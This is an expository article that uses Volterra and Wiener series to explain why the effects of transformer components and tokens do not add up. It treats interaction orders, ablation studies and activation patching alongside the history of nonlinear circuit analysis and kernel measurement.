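# Volterra series and the expansion of deep networks into interaction orders

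## Systems with memory, transformers, and three meanings of "order"

A Volterra series expresses the output of a nonlinear system as the sum of a constant, a linear part, a part containing products of two inputs, a part containing products of three, and so on. It is named after the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra, whose work on the underlying theory dates from 1887. Norbert Wiener brought the idea into engineering in 1942 with an analysis of radar noise in a nonlinear receiver. Engineers and neuroscientists later used it to describe amplifiers and nerve cells from their inputs and outputs. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now expand them into similar sums. Some group the terms by polynomial degree, some by how many words act together, and some by the route a signal takes through the layers.

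### Inputs, outputs and memory

A system, in the engineer's sense, is a rule that turns an input signal into an output signal. If the system has memory, its output at time $t$ depends on the input history $x(t), x(t-1), x(t-2)$ and so on, and not only on the present value. A lecture hall is an example. A microphone at the back picks up the speaker's voice along with echoes of what the speaker said a moment ago. To a good approximation this system is linear, which means that the output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

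$$y(t) = h(0)\,x(t) + h(1)\,x(t-1) + h(2)\,x(t-2) + \dots$$

The weights $h$ form the system's kernel. An engineer can read them off the recording of a single clap and use them to predict the response to any sound, because any sound is a series of claps of different loudness whose echoes add together.

A weighted sum of past inputs cannot describe an overdriven guitar amplifier. Doubling the input less than doubles the output, and the response to two pulses in quick succession differs from the sum of the responses to each pulse alone. The Volterra series adds terms in products of inputs, such as $x(t)\,x(t-1)$, each with its own weight. It generalizes the Taylor series from ordinary functions to systems with memory.

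A Taylor series approximates a function $f$ near a chosen point $a$ by a polynomial whose coefficients come from the derivatives of $f$ at that point:

$$f(x) = f(a) + f'(a)(x-a) + \frac{f''(a)}{2}(x-a)^2 + \dots + \frac{f^{(n)}(a)}{n!}(x-a)^n + R_n(x)$$

Truncation means dropping every term above the $n$-th power, and the remainder $R_n$ is the difference between the function and the sum of the terms kept. For a smooth function, $R_n$ equals $f^{(n+1)}(c)\,(x-a)^{n+1}/(n+1)!$ for some $c$ between $a$ and $x$, so its size depends on how far $x$ is from $a$ and how large the $(n+1)$-th derivative is between them.

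A truncated Taylor series can become much less accurate as the input moves away from the expansion point. The exponential function, which transformers use in the attention softmax, is an example. Its series around zero, up to second degree, is $1 + x + x^2/2$. At $x = 0.1$ this gives 1.105, with an error of less than 0.0002. At $x = 3$ it gives 8.5, while the true value is about 20.1. More terms would correct the error at $x = 3$, but for many other functions no number of terms helps once the input passes a certain size.

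The coefficients also depend on the expansion point $a$. Around zero, $x^2$ has only a quadratic term. Around one, with $u = x - 1$, the same function is $1 + 2u + u^2$, which also has a constant and a linear term. So any description of "the linear part of the system" needs to specify the expansion point.

### What a transformer computes

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. The usual kind takes the text so far and produces a score for every possible next piece of text. It too is a system with memory, because its output at each position depends on the input at that position and at earlier ones.

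The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. A table assigns each token a vector, its embedding, typically with thousands of entries. The embedding, together with information about position in many models, starts a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. With $h_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$, *Topological Steering* (2026) gives the standard layer in two lines:

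$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_{1:T})\big)_t, \qquad h_t^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_t + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde h_t)\big)$$

LN denotes normalisation. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each one, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Some models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. Both versions divide by a quantity that depends on the whole vector, which will complicate polynomial expansions.

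Attn is the attention layer, the only place where information moves between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For position $i$ it computes weights over all positions $j$ up to $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

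where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This function, exponentials divided by their sum, is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The weights form the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values $v_j$ with them, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$.

The MLP, or feedforward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

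After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Aboulalaâ notes, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Experimenters therefore often measure the difference between two logits.

### Why researchers split the output, and why the parts do not add up

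Developers train these networks and do not write their internal rules, and they go on finding unexpected behaviour long after training ends. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the task of explaining a network to that of a programmer who recovers readable source code from a compiled program. Such work needs pieces small enough to study one at a time, and the residual stream seems to offer them for free. Since every layer only adds to it, the final vector is a sum, and so are the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out (leaving aside the normalisation that most models apply just before the final matrix $W_U$):

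$$\text{logits} = \Big(\text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big) W_U$$

The equation is exact, and a researcher can use it to say that a given head added 0.4 to the logit for "Paris" on a given prompt. It does not give the effect of removing that head. Later heads and MLPs take the residual stream as input, so deleting one term of the sum also changes others.

A toy function makes the arithmetic plain. Let

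$$y = (x_1 + 0.5\,x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_1 x_2 + 0.25\,x_2^2$$

and set both inputs to one, so that $y = 2.25$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $y$ by 2. Setting $x_2$ to zero instead lowers it by 1.25. The two effects sum to 3.25, more than there was to lose, because each removal also destroys the term $x_1 x_2$, and the sum therefore counts that term twice.

Real networks show the same excess. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines groups of attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence. It compares the effects of disabling five prominent heads in a group, disabling the rest, and disabling the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of disabling the two parts separately added up to much more than the effect of disabling the whole group.

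The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of this. It tests GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The intact model favours the correct name over the wrong one by a logit difference of 2.57. Earlier research had identified three heads that write the correct name to the output and eight more that take over when those three fail.

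| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The eleven heads together account for half of the behaviour, but adding up the effects of removing each one alone gives only about a quarter. Removing random sets of eleven heads had roughly additive effects, so the discrepancy is specific to this group rather than a general artefact of breaking the model in many places.

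In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and transplants one component's output from one run into the other. If effects were additive, transplanting in either direction would give the same answer. They prove that the gap between the two answers is the change in the component's output, times the change in everything that bypasses it, times an average second derivative of the layers downstream. This product is exactly the mixed second-degree term of a Taylor expansion, with the remainder absorbed by the averaging. It is zero when the downstream layers are linear (up to a constant) over the range being averaged.

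It also shrinks when the two prompts are close, as their measurements show. On the same task with names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads in the two directions were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.919) when the second prompt only swapped the names. With a more different second prompt, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. A one-at-a-time account of a network can therefore be nearly right for small changes and badly wrong for large ones, just as $1 + x + x^2/2$ approximates the exponential well only when $x$ is small.

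Words in the input interact too. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with an unambiguous right answer. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. A standard method that scores words individually attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly helped. Their own method attributed the errors to four words jointly, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors. This is a single prompt, chosen to illustrate the point. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that, across four datasets, a model of the output that included interactions reproduced the effects of masking parts of the input about 20% more faithfully than single-feature scores did.

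### Degree, token interaction order and path order

All of this research uses the words "first-order", "second-order" and "higher-order" to describe terms, but not always with the same meaning. "Order" can refer to three different quantities, which need separate names.

In Taylor and Volterra series, order means degree, the number of input factors that a term multiplies together. Token interaction order is the number of distinct input tokens on which a term jointly depends. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the toy function stand for two tokens, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2$ both have degree two, but the first has token interaction order two and the second has order one. The two measures can differ more in a transformer, because each token enters as a vector with many entries. For example, a product of five entries from one token's embedding has degree five and token interaction order one.

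Expanding a network's layers gives a sum over paths from input to output. Path order is the number of network components, such as attention heads, that a path passes through. When Elhage and colleagues write of "nth order terms", they mean paths through $n$ attention heads. They also point out that in a transformer with only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the tokens if one records the attention patterns and then holds them fixed. A path through two heads then has path order two, but degree one and token interaction order one.

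When the attention pattern varies with the text again, a single head still has path order one, but its output has no finite degree because its attention weights contain exponentials, whose Taylor series never end. The output can also depend jointly on all the tokens so far, because the softmax denominator sums over every position up to the present one.

The first two senses are easy to confuse because they agree in one common setting. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers tokens that take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, and defines interaction order as the size of the largest set of tokens whose joint product matters. Any square then equals one, so the toy function reduces to $1.25 + x_1 x_2$, and its degree equals the number of interacting inputs. The paper also describes a single attention layer as an order-two operation. That is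 right for the score $q_i \cdot k_j$, which pairs two tokens, but too low for the layer's output, for the reason given earlier. The paper proves the narrower claim that a single layer cannot solve certain matching problems involving three or more tokens if its size and numerical precision are too small for the length of the text.

Gong and colleagues define interaction order as the number of components whose joint removal has an effect beyond that of removing fewer of them. This differs from path order because two heads in the same layer can interact through the nonlinear layers above them, even though they run in parallel and no path passes through both. On a set of history questions, Butler and colleagues found that heads in early layers contributed largely independently, while in later layers most of the contribution came from interactions among heads of the same layer.

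Expansions by degree have by far the longest history. The people who used them on circuits and neurons had to find out when the infinite sum converges, how many coefficients they could feasibly estimate, and which ones their data could determine. Some of what they learned over a century may also apply to expansions by interacting tokens and by paths.

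## The Volterra series and how kernels follow from known equations

For an input $x(t)$ that varies continuously in time, the Volterra series is

$$y(t) = h_0 + \int h_1(\tau)\,x(t-\tau)\,d\tau + \iint h_2(\sigma,\tau)\,x(t-\sigma)\,x(t-\tau)\,d\sigma\,d\tau + \dots$$

When the input comes in discrete steps, sums replace the integrals:

$$y(t) = h_0 + \sum_i h_1(i)\,x(t-i) + \sum_{i,j} h_2(i,j)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j) + \sum_{i,j,k} h_3(i,j,k)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j)\,x(t-k) + \dots$$

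Each function $h_n$ is the kernel of order $n$, and the term that contains it has degree $n$. The lags start at zero because a physical system cannot respond to inputs that have not yet arrived. George (1959), in *Continuous Nonlinear Systems*, describes the series as a set of subsystems, one linear, one quadratic, one cubic and so on, that receive the same input and whose outputs are added together.

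The first-order kernel is the echo pattern of the lecture hall. The second-order kernel is a table whose diagonal entries $h_2(i,i)$ weight the squares of single inputs and whose other entries weight products of two different inputs. If $h_2(1,3)$ is negative, two positive inputs at lags 1 and 3 have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, as in a nerve cell whose response weakens with repeated input. The third-order kernel weights triples, so it describes how the effect of a pair changes with a third input. If every kernel is zero except where all its lags are zero, the system has no memory and the series reduces to an ordinary power series in $x(t)$.

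Different kernels $h_2$ can describe the same system. The product $x(t)\,x(t-1)$ appears twice in the double sum, once with weight $h_2(0,1)$ and once with weight $h_2(1,0)$, and only the total of the two affects the output. Weights of 3 and 1 are therefore equivalent to weights of 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. Engineers usually remove this ambiguity by averaging each kernel over all orderings of its lags, of which there are $n!$ for a kernel of order $n$. Boyd, Chua and Desoer (1984), in *Analytical Foundations of Volterra Series*, prove that there is no other ambiguity, since two series give the same output for all sufficiently small inputs exactly when their symmetrised kernels agree at every order. An equally valid convention puts the total weight on the entry whose lags are in increasing order and sets the other orderings to zero. Comparing a kernel entry between two publications requires knowing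 which convention each one follows, because the off-diagonal entries of $h_2$ that the second convention keeps are twice as large as in the first.

A symmetric kernel can also be measured by experiment. Niknejad (2014), in *Volterra/Wiener Representation of Non-Linear Systems*, considers a purely second-degree system that receives two unit pulses a time $T$ apart. The response is $h_2(t,t) + 2h_2(t,t-T) + h_2(t-T,t-T)$. The first and last terms are the responses to each pulse alone. Subtracting them leaves twice the kernel entry for that pair of lags, and varying $T$ gives the other entries. Researchers do the same subtraction when they compare the effect of removing two attention heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

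### From Volterra to the circuit engineers

In 1887, Volterra began studying quantities that depend on all the values of a function over an interval, which arose often in physics and which Jacques Hadamard later named functionals. Volterra studied when functionals are continuous and differentiable, then expanded them as Taylor had expanded ordinary functions. This expansion requires derivatives of every order. Mattera recounts in *Exposure of Impact of Cyclostationarity Exploitation on Volterra System Identification* that the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet widened the class of systems by a different argument. Fréchet proved in 1910 that a finite series can approximate any continuous functional as closely as one likes if the inputs come from a compact set (roughly, they are bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast). The theorem does not give the number of terms needed. It also does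 not guarantee that the low-order kernels stay the same as the approximation improves, whereas adding a term to a Taylor series leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged.

Wiener's wartime report of 1942 analyzed a single circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor, in which the resistor's response contained a squared term. Wiener wrote the output voltage as a series in the input voltage, then let the input be random noise and averaged. Mattera considers the averaging the real novelty and the series a rediscovery, narrower than what Volterra and Fréchet already had. It is less clear whether Wiener knew the earlier work. Mattera points out that Wiener's 1958 book on nonlinear problems mentions neither Volterra nor Fréchet, but Araujo-Simon (2023), in *Compositional nonlinear audio signal processing with Volterra series*, writes that Wiener had taken an interest in the subject decades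 before.

The link became explicit only at the end of the 1950s. J. F. Barrett applied the series systematically in Britain in 1957. At MIT, according to Mattera, the first report to cite Volterra was Brilliant's *Theory of the analysis of nonlinear systems* (1958), and George's followed a year later. Brilliant studied which systems have such a series, and George developed an algebra for calculating with it in systems that engineers build by connecting simpler ones.

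### A filter, a square and a second filter

The simplest system that needs both memory and products has three stages. A linear filter mixes present and past inputs, a memoryless nonlinearity bends the result, and another filter mixes again. With small numbers the whole calculation fits on a page. Let

$$u(t) = x(t) + 0.5\,x(t-1), \qquad v(t) = u(t) + 0.2\,u(t)^2, \qquad y(t) = v(t) - 0.5\,v(t-1).$$

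The linear part comes from ignoring the square. Substituting $u$ for $v$ in the last equation gives

$$x(t) + 0.5\,x(t-1) - 0.5\,x(t-1) - 0.25\,x(t-2) = x(t) - 0.25\,x(t-2),$$

so $h_1(0) = 1$, $h_1(1) = 0$ and $h_1(2) = -0.25$. For the quadratic part, expand the square at time $t$, which is $x(t)^2 + x(t)\,x(t-1) + 0.25\,x(t-1)^2$, then subtract half of the same expression one step earlier, and multiply everything by 0.2:

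$$0.2\,x(t)^2 + 0.2\,x(t)\,x(t-1) - 0.05\,x(t-1)^2 - 0.1\,x(t-1)\,x(t-2) - 0.025\,x(t-2)^2.$$

Splitting each mixed product equally between its two places in the table gives the symmetric kernel.

| $h_2(i,j)$ | $j=0$ | $j=1$ | $j=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i=0$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $i=1$ | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| $i=2$ | 0 | −0.05 | −0.025 |

We can check the series with $x(t) = 1$, $x(t-1) = 2$ and $x(t-2) = 0$. Running the three stages gives $u = 2$ at both times, $v = 2.8$ at both times, and $y = 2.8 - 1.4 = 1.4$. The series gives a linear part of 1 and a quadratic part of $0.2 + 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.4$, for the same total. If all the inputs double, the linear part doubles to 2 and the quadratic part quadruples to 1.6, and running the stages also gives their sum, 3.6. The series has no remainder because the only nonlinearity is a square and nothing feeds back.

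The input one step back has zero weight in the linear kernel because the second filter cancels what the first one let through. It still appears in three of the five quadratic terms, so an analyst who stopped at first order would wrongly conclude that it does not matter. In the check above, it accounts for half of the quadratic contribution, and without this input the output would be 1.2.

With general filters, $g$ before the nonlinearity $u + a u^2$ and $k$ after it, the kernels are

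$$h_1(i) = \sum_m k(m)\,g(i-m), \qquad h_2(i,j) = a\sum_m k(m)\,g(i-m)\,g(j-m).$$

The second formula explains the pattern in the table. The first filter produces a small block of weights, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and the second filter slides copies of that block down the diagonal and adds them with its own weights. In continuous time the formulas get longer. George takes a pure squarer between two filters whose responses to a pulse decay exponentially, as $Ae^{-\alpha t}$ before it and $Be^{-\beta t}$ after it. The second-order kernel is then

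$$h_2(t_1,t_2) = \frac{A^2B}{2\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-\alpha(t_1+t_2)}\left(e^{(2\alpha-\beta)\min(t_1,t_2)} - 1\right).$$

Even though this is about as simple as a nonlinear system with memory can be, its kernel's slope changes abruptly where the time arguments are equal. George used the example to argue for working with frequencies instead of times, because the kernel is a single fraction when written in terms of frequency.

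### Degrees multiply in a cascade

When a system of degree $p$ feeds a system of degree $q$, the cascade has degree $pq$. Multiplying the input by a constant $c$ multiplies the first system's output by $c^p$, and therefore the second system's output by $(c^p)^q = c^{pq}$. Applying both systems to the same input and multiplying their outputs would instead give degree $p+q$.

Real stages contain several degrees at once, and these mix. Let the inner stage produce a linear part $P_1$ and a quadratic part $P_2$, and let the outer stage square its input:

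$$(P_1 + P_2)^2 = P_1^2 + 2P_1P_2 + P_2^2.$$

The results have degrees two, three and four. The cross term $2P_1P_2$ is cubic although neither stage contains a cube. For ordinary power series without constant terms, with outer coefficients $a_k$ and inner coefficients $b_i$, the coefficient of degree $n$ in the composition is

$$c_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k \sum_{i_1+\dots+i_k=n} b_{i_1} b_{i_2}\cdots b_{i_k}.$$

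The formula covers every degree $k$ of the outer stage and every way of giving its $k$ factors degrees that add up to $n$. Degree four, for instance, can be formed in eight ways: 4; 1+3, 3+1 and 2+2; the three orderings of 1+1+2; and 1+1+1+1. The number of ways doubles with each further degree. Boyd and colleagues prove that Volterra kernels obey the same formula, with the time shifts of the filter example in place of plain multiplication.

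George shows that a sum in the outer stage of a composition splits. Applying $J+K$ to the output of $L$ gives the same result as applying $J$ and $K$ to it separately and adding the results. A sum in the inner stage splits only if the outer stage is linear. The logits of a transformer with fixed attention patterns and no MLPs or normalisation therefore split into a sum over separate paths, while any nonlinear layer downstream creates products between paths. The order of the stages also matters. If $J$ turns $x$ into $ax^2$ and $K$ turns it into $bx^2$, then applying $K$ and then $J$ gives $ab^2x^4$, while applying $J$ and then $K$ gives $a^2bx^4$.

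If an inner stage adds a constant, it shifts the point around which the outer stage is expanded. Each higher-degree term of the outer stage then also contributes to the lower degrees of the result, just as $x^2$ gains a linear term when expanded around one. Many neural networks add such constants, called biases, in every layer.

A deep network is a long cascade, and the residual stream gives each layer the form "input plus a function of the input", like the middle stage of the filter example. Take twelve identical stages $v = u + 0.1u^2$ and an input of 1. One stage is close to linear, with an output of 1.1. Twelve stages give a polynomial of degree $2^{12} = 4096$ and an output of about 19.7. The terms of degree one, two and three contribute 1, 1.2 and 1.32, or 3.52 in all, so more than four fifths of the output comes from terms of degree four and above. A network can therefore be far from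 linear even if each of its layers is nearly linear. A transformer need not behave like this, because trained layers need not all change the residual stream in the same direction, and normalisation limits the size of what enters each one.

### Kernels from a circuit's equations

The filter example had no feedback, so substitution was enough. Most circuits need equations in which the unknown voltage appears on both sides. Consider a current $x$ that flows into a capacitor and a resistor in parallel, where the resistor conducts slightly better at higher voltage. In convenient units the voltage $y$ satisfies

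$$\frac{dy}{dt} + y + \varepsilon y^2 = x.$$

The engineers' trick is to feed in exponentials. A linear filter that receives $e^{st}$ returns the same exponential multiplied by a number $H_1(s)$, its gain. Here, with the square left out, substitution gives $sH_1 + H_1 = 1$, or $H_1(s) = 1/(s+1)$. Now feed in two exponentials at once, $e^{s_1t} + e^{s_2t}$. The square of the response contains their product, $e^{(s_1+s_2)t}$, an exponential that was not in the input. Its coefficient in the output is $2H_2(s_1,s_2)$, where $H_2$ is the second-order kernel in the frequency domain (its two-variable Laplace transform). Collecting everything in the circuit equation that multiplies $e^{(s_1+s_2)t}$ gives

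$$(s_1+s_2+1)\,2H_2(s_1,s_2) + 2\varepsilon\,H_1(s_1)H_1(s_2) = 0,$$

and therefore

$$H_2(s_1,s_2) = -\varepsilon\,H_1(s_1)\,H_1(s_2)\,H_1(s_1+s_2).$$

The result is a filter–square–filter system again. The circuit filters each input, squares the result, and filters the square. Three exponentials give the third-order kernel in the same way:

$$H_3 = -\tfrac{2\varepsilon}{3}\,H_1(s_1+s_2+s_3)\,\big[H_1(s_1)H_2(s_2,s_3) + H_1(s_2)H_2(s_1,s_3) + H_1(s_3)H_2(s_1,s_2)\big].$$

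Niknejad calls this the growing exponential method. In general, $n$ exponentials yield $n!$ times the symmetric kernel of order $n$. The method is practical because the engineer never has to solve a nonlinear equation, only the same linear circuit at each order, driven by products of known lower-order results.

For a constant input, the three kernels give $y = x - \varepsilon x^2 + 2\varepsilon^2x^3$, the first three terms of the series solution to the quadratic $y + \varepsilon y^2 = x$. The circuit's only nonlinearity is a square, but the output is fed back into that square, so the series has infinitely many terms, unlike the one in the filter example. Boyd and colleagues prove that a broad class of such equations has a Volterra series as long as the input stays small, the functions are smooth enough, and the resting state is stable.

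### Harmonics, intermodulation and a transistor amplifier

A sinusoid is the sum of two exponentials, $\cos\omega t = (e^{j\omega t} + e^{-j\omega t})/2$ with $j = \sqrt{-1}$, so the same kernels give the response to pure tones. A second-degree term combines two exponentials at a time, so a single tone produces a constant shift and a second harmonic, which has twice the tone's frequency. A third-degree term produces a third harmonic and a component at the original frequency. When the input has several tones, the output also has components at sums and differences of their frequencies, which engineers call intermodulation products.

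The circuit above shows how memory affects distortion. Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and let the input be a tone of amplitude one. For a very slow tone, the second harmonic has 5% of the amplitude of the fundamental, as in a memoryless power series. At $\omega = 1$ the formula for $H_2$ gives 1.6%, because the capacitor responds less at the doubled frequency. Doubling the input amplitude doubles the percentage. For third-degree distortion, the percentage grows with the square of the amplitude, so an engineer can tell the orders apart by varying the input amplitude. A fifth-degree term also contributes to the third harmonic, but its share is negligible at low amplitude.

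The Volterra series suited amplifiers that were designed to be linear and came close. The distortion in a good amplifier is so small that two or three orders are enough to describe it. Engineers want to know this distortion tone by tone, and the frequency-domain kernels give it in that form. George had warned in 1959 that "violent" nonlinearities, such as an ideal clipper that cuts off everything above a fixed level, would need so many terms that the method would lose much of its value.

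Narayanan (1967), in *Transistor Distortion Analysis Using Volterra Series Representation*, applied the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories because long-distance cable systems were moving to higher frequencies and intermodulation in their transistors created noise. The transistor model had four nonlinearities: the exponential relation between emitter current and voltage, a current gain that varies with current, avalanche multiplication at high voltage, and a capacitance that depends on voltage. Narayanan expanded each one to third degree. The circuit had three nodes, which gave three equations for nine unknown kernels, one of each order at each node. As in the small circuit above, the orders separate, so a computer program could solve for the linear kernels first, use them to find the second-order kernels, and use both to find the third-order kernels. Each step used the same matrix, evaluated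 at a new sum of frequencies.

Narayanan treated two transistor stages in a row as one larger circuit and compared the calculated distortion with measurements. The figures are in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), for a wanted output signal of one milliwatt.

| Distortion | Measured | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Second harmonic | −87 dBm | −88.7 dBm |
| Third harmonic | −112 dBm | −116.6 dBm |

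Narayanan calls the agreement good. The computed second harmonic has about two thirds of the measured power and the computed third harmonic about one third, so the error grows with the order. Still, the calculation started from the properties of the components and came within a factor of three for both harmonics, even though the measured second harmonic carries two billionths of the signal's power and the third is hundreds of times weaker than the second.

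The composition rule had practical uses of its own. Write $D$ for the kernels of the first stage and $E$ for those of the second. The second-order kernel of the pair is

$$F_2(s_1,s_2) = E_1(s_1+s_2)\,D_2(s_1,s_2) + E_2(s_1,s_2)\,D_1(s_1)\,D_1(s_2).$$

Second-order distortion arises in a two-stage amplifier when the first stage distorts the tones and the second amplifies the distortion, or when the first amplifies the tones and the second distorts them. At third order there is also a cross term, in which the second stage's quadratic kernel combines an original tone with a distortion product from the first stage. The formula shows when earlier stages matter for distortion, although engineers often assumed that only the last stage did. In an example from Narayanan, adding a perfectly linear filter between stages raised the gain by 18 decibels at 0.7 MHz, the difference frequency of two tones,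 and lowered it by 8 decibels at each of the tones, 15.2 and 14.5 MHz. Relative to the wanted signal, the distortion became worse by the sum of the three figures, 34 decibels, or about 2,500 times in power.

The analysis also predicted that two of the three standard ways of wiring a transistor would distort more as frequency rose. Later measurements, made possible by a new test set, supported this. Third-order distortion was 8 decibels worse at 36.5 MHz than at 17.3 MHz in the wiring predicted to worsen, but only about 1 decibel worse in the third arrangement.

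Engineers still use the Volterra method to calculate "small, but nevertheless troublesome, distortion terms" in transistor amplifiers (Zhang, *Volterra Series*, 2008). However, Niknejad estimates that an ordinary power series is enough for 90% of circuits. Gopal, Nakhla and colleagues (1978), in *Distortion analysis of transistor networks*, compared the Volterra method with harmonic balance, which assumes that the output consists of harmonics and solves for all of them together without expanding in powers of the input. The two methods gave identical results for very small signals, but only harmonic balance also worked for large ones.

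## Wiener's orthogonal series and measuring kernels with noise

An engineer can calculate a circuit's kernels from its equations, but a physiologist studying a nerve cell usually has only a record of inputs and outputs, and has to find kernels that reproduce the record.

This is difficult because the terms of a Volterra series are correlated with one another. Take a system without memory whose input $x$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $s$. Whatever the variance, $x$ and $x^3$ have a correlation of 0.77. If a researcher fits only a linear term, its coefficient will therefore include much of the cubic term's contribution and will have to be revised when the cubic term is added. Similarly, $x^2$ overlaps with the constant term because its mean is $s$, not zero. The researcher therefore has to estimate all the coefficients together. *The Identification of Nonlinear Biological Systems*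 (Korenberg and Hunter, 1990) explains that in continuous time this means solving simultaneous integral equations.

### Making the terms uncorrelated

Wiener (1958), in *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory*, avoided the simultaneous equations by rearranging the series for white Gaussian noise input. In discrete time, this noise is a sequence of independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and the same variance $s$. A product of draws, in which the same draw may appear more than once, has an average of zero if the number of factors is odd. If the number of factors $n$ is even, the average is $s^{n/2}$ times the number of ways to divide the factors into pairs so that both factors in each pair are the same draw. For example, if $x$ is one draw, the average of $x^4$ is $3s^2$ because four factors can be paired in three ways.

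Two terms are orthogonal if the average of their product is zero. A first-degree term is already orthogonal to any constant. For second degree, Wiener starts with a general quadratic expression,

$$\sum_{i,j} k_2(i,j)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j) + \sum_i c_1(i)\,x(t-i) + c_0,$$

and chooses $c_1$ and $c_0$ to make it orthogonal to everything of lower degree. Multiplying by a constant and averaging gives $s\sum_i k_2(i,i) + c_0 = 0$, which fixes $c_0$. Multiplying by a single input $x(t-m)$ and averaging leaves only $s\,c_1(m) = 0$, since the other products have an odd number of factors. The second-order Wiener term is therefore

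$$G_2 = \sum_{i,j} k_2(i,j)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j) - s\sum_i k_2(i,i).$$

At third order the same procedure subtracts a linear part:

$$G_3 = \sum_{i,j,l} k_3(i,j,l)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j)\,x(t-l) - 3s\sum_{i,j} k_3(i,j,j)\,x(t-i).$$

The Wiener series is the sum $y = G_0 + G_1 + G_2 + \dots$, where $G_0$ is a constant $k_0$ and $G_1$ is a sum of the inputs weighted by $k_1$. The functions $k_n$ are the Wiener kernels.

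With only one input variable, the terms reduce to the Hermite polynomials,

$$1, \quad x, \quad x^2 - s, \quad x^3 - 3sx, \quad x^4 - 6sx^2 + 3s^2, \ \dots$$

Each polynomial follows from the previous two by the rule $H_{j+1} = xH_j - jsH_{j-1}$. For systems with memory, Carini, Orcioni and colleagues write the series in terms of products of these polynomials, with one factor for each distinct lag, in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Wiener Basis Functions and Multiple-Variance Perfect Sequences* (2019). A typical third-order product is $(x(t)^2 - s)\,x(t-1)$.

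Wiener proves that the average of $G_n^2$ is $n!\,s^n$ times the sum of the squared entries of $k_n$. Since the orders are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output, so a researcher can calculate the share of that variance each order explains. Adding higher orders also leaves the lower ones unchanged, which Fréchet's theorem did not guarantee for polynomial approximations. Franz and Schölkopf (2006) note in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* that a Wiener series cut off at any order has the smallest mean squared error of any Volterra series of that order. These results hold only for the noise Wiener used to define the terms.

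### The Lee–Schetzen method

Wiener proposed expanding each kernel in Laguerre functions, a standard set that electrical networks can generate, and measuring the coefficients one by one. At MIT, Lee and Schetzen (1961), in the progress report *Statistical Communication Theory*, replaced this with a direct measurement of each kernel entry. Their method needed only the noise and the response, which an experimenter could record on two tracks of a magnetic tape. *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation* (Lee and Schetzen, 1965) presented the full method. In discrete time, it works as follows.

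1. Feed the system white Gaussian noise of variance $s$ and record input and output.
2. Take the average output as $k_0$ and subtract it.
3. For each lag $i$, multiply what is left by $x(t-i)$, average over time, and divide by $s$. This gives $k_1(i)$.
4. Compute the first-order response $G_1$ from these values and subtract that too.
5. For each pair of lags, multiply the residue by $x(t-i)\,x(t-j)$, average, and divide by $2s^2$. This gives $k_2(i,j)$.

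Higher orders repeat the last two steps. With a bar for the average over time, the general formula is

$$k_n(i_1,\dots,i_n) = \frac{1}{n!\,s^n}\;\overline{\Big(y(t) - \sum_{m<n} G_m(t)\Big)\,x(t-i_1)\cdots x(t-i_n)}.$$

Orders above $n$ contribute nothing to the average because they are orthogonal to every product of $n$ inputs. The factor $n!$ is the number of ways to pair the $n$ inputs in the product with the $n$ inputs in $G_n$.

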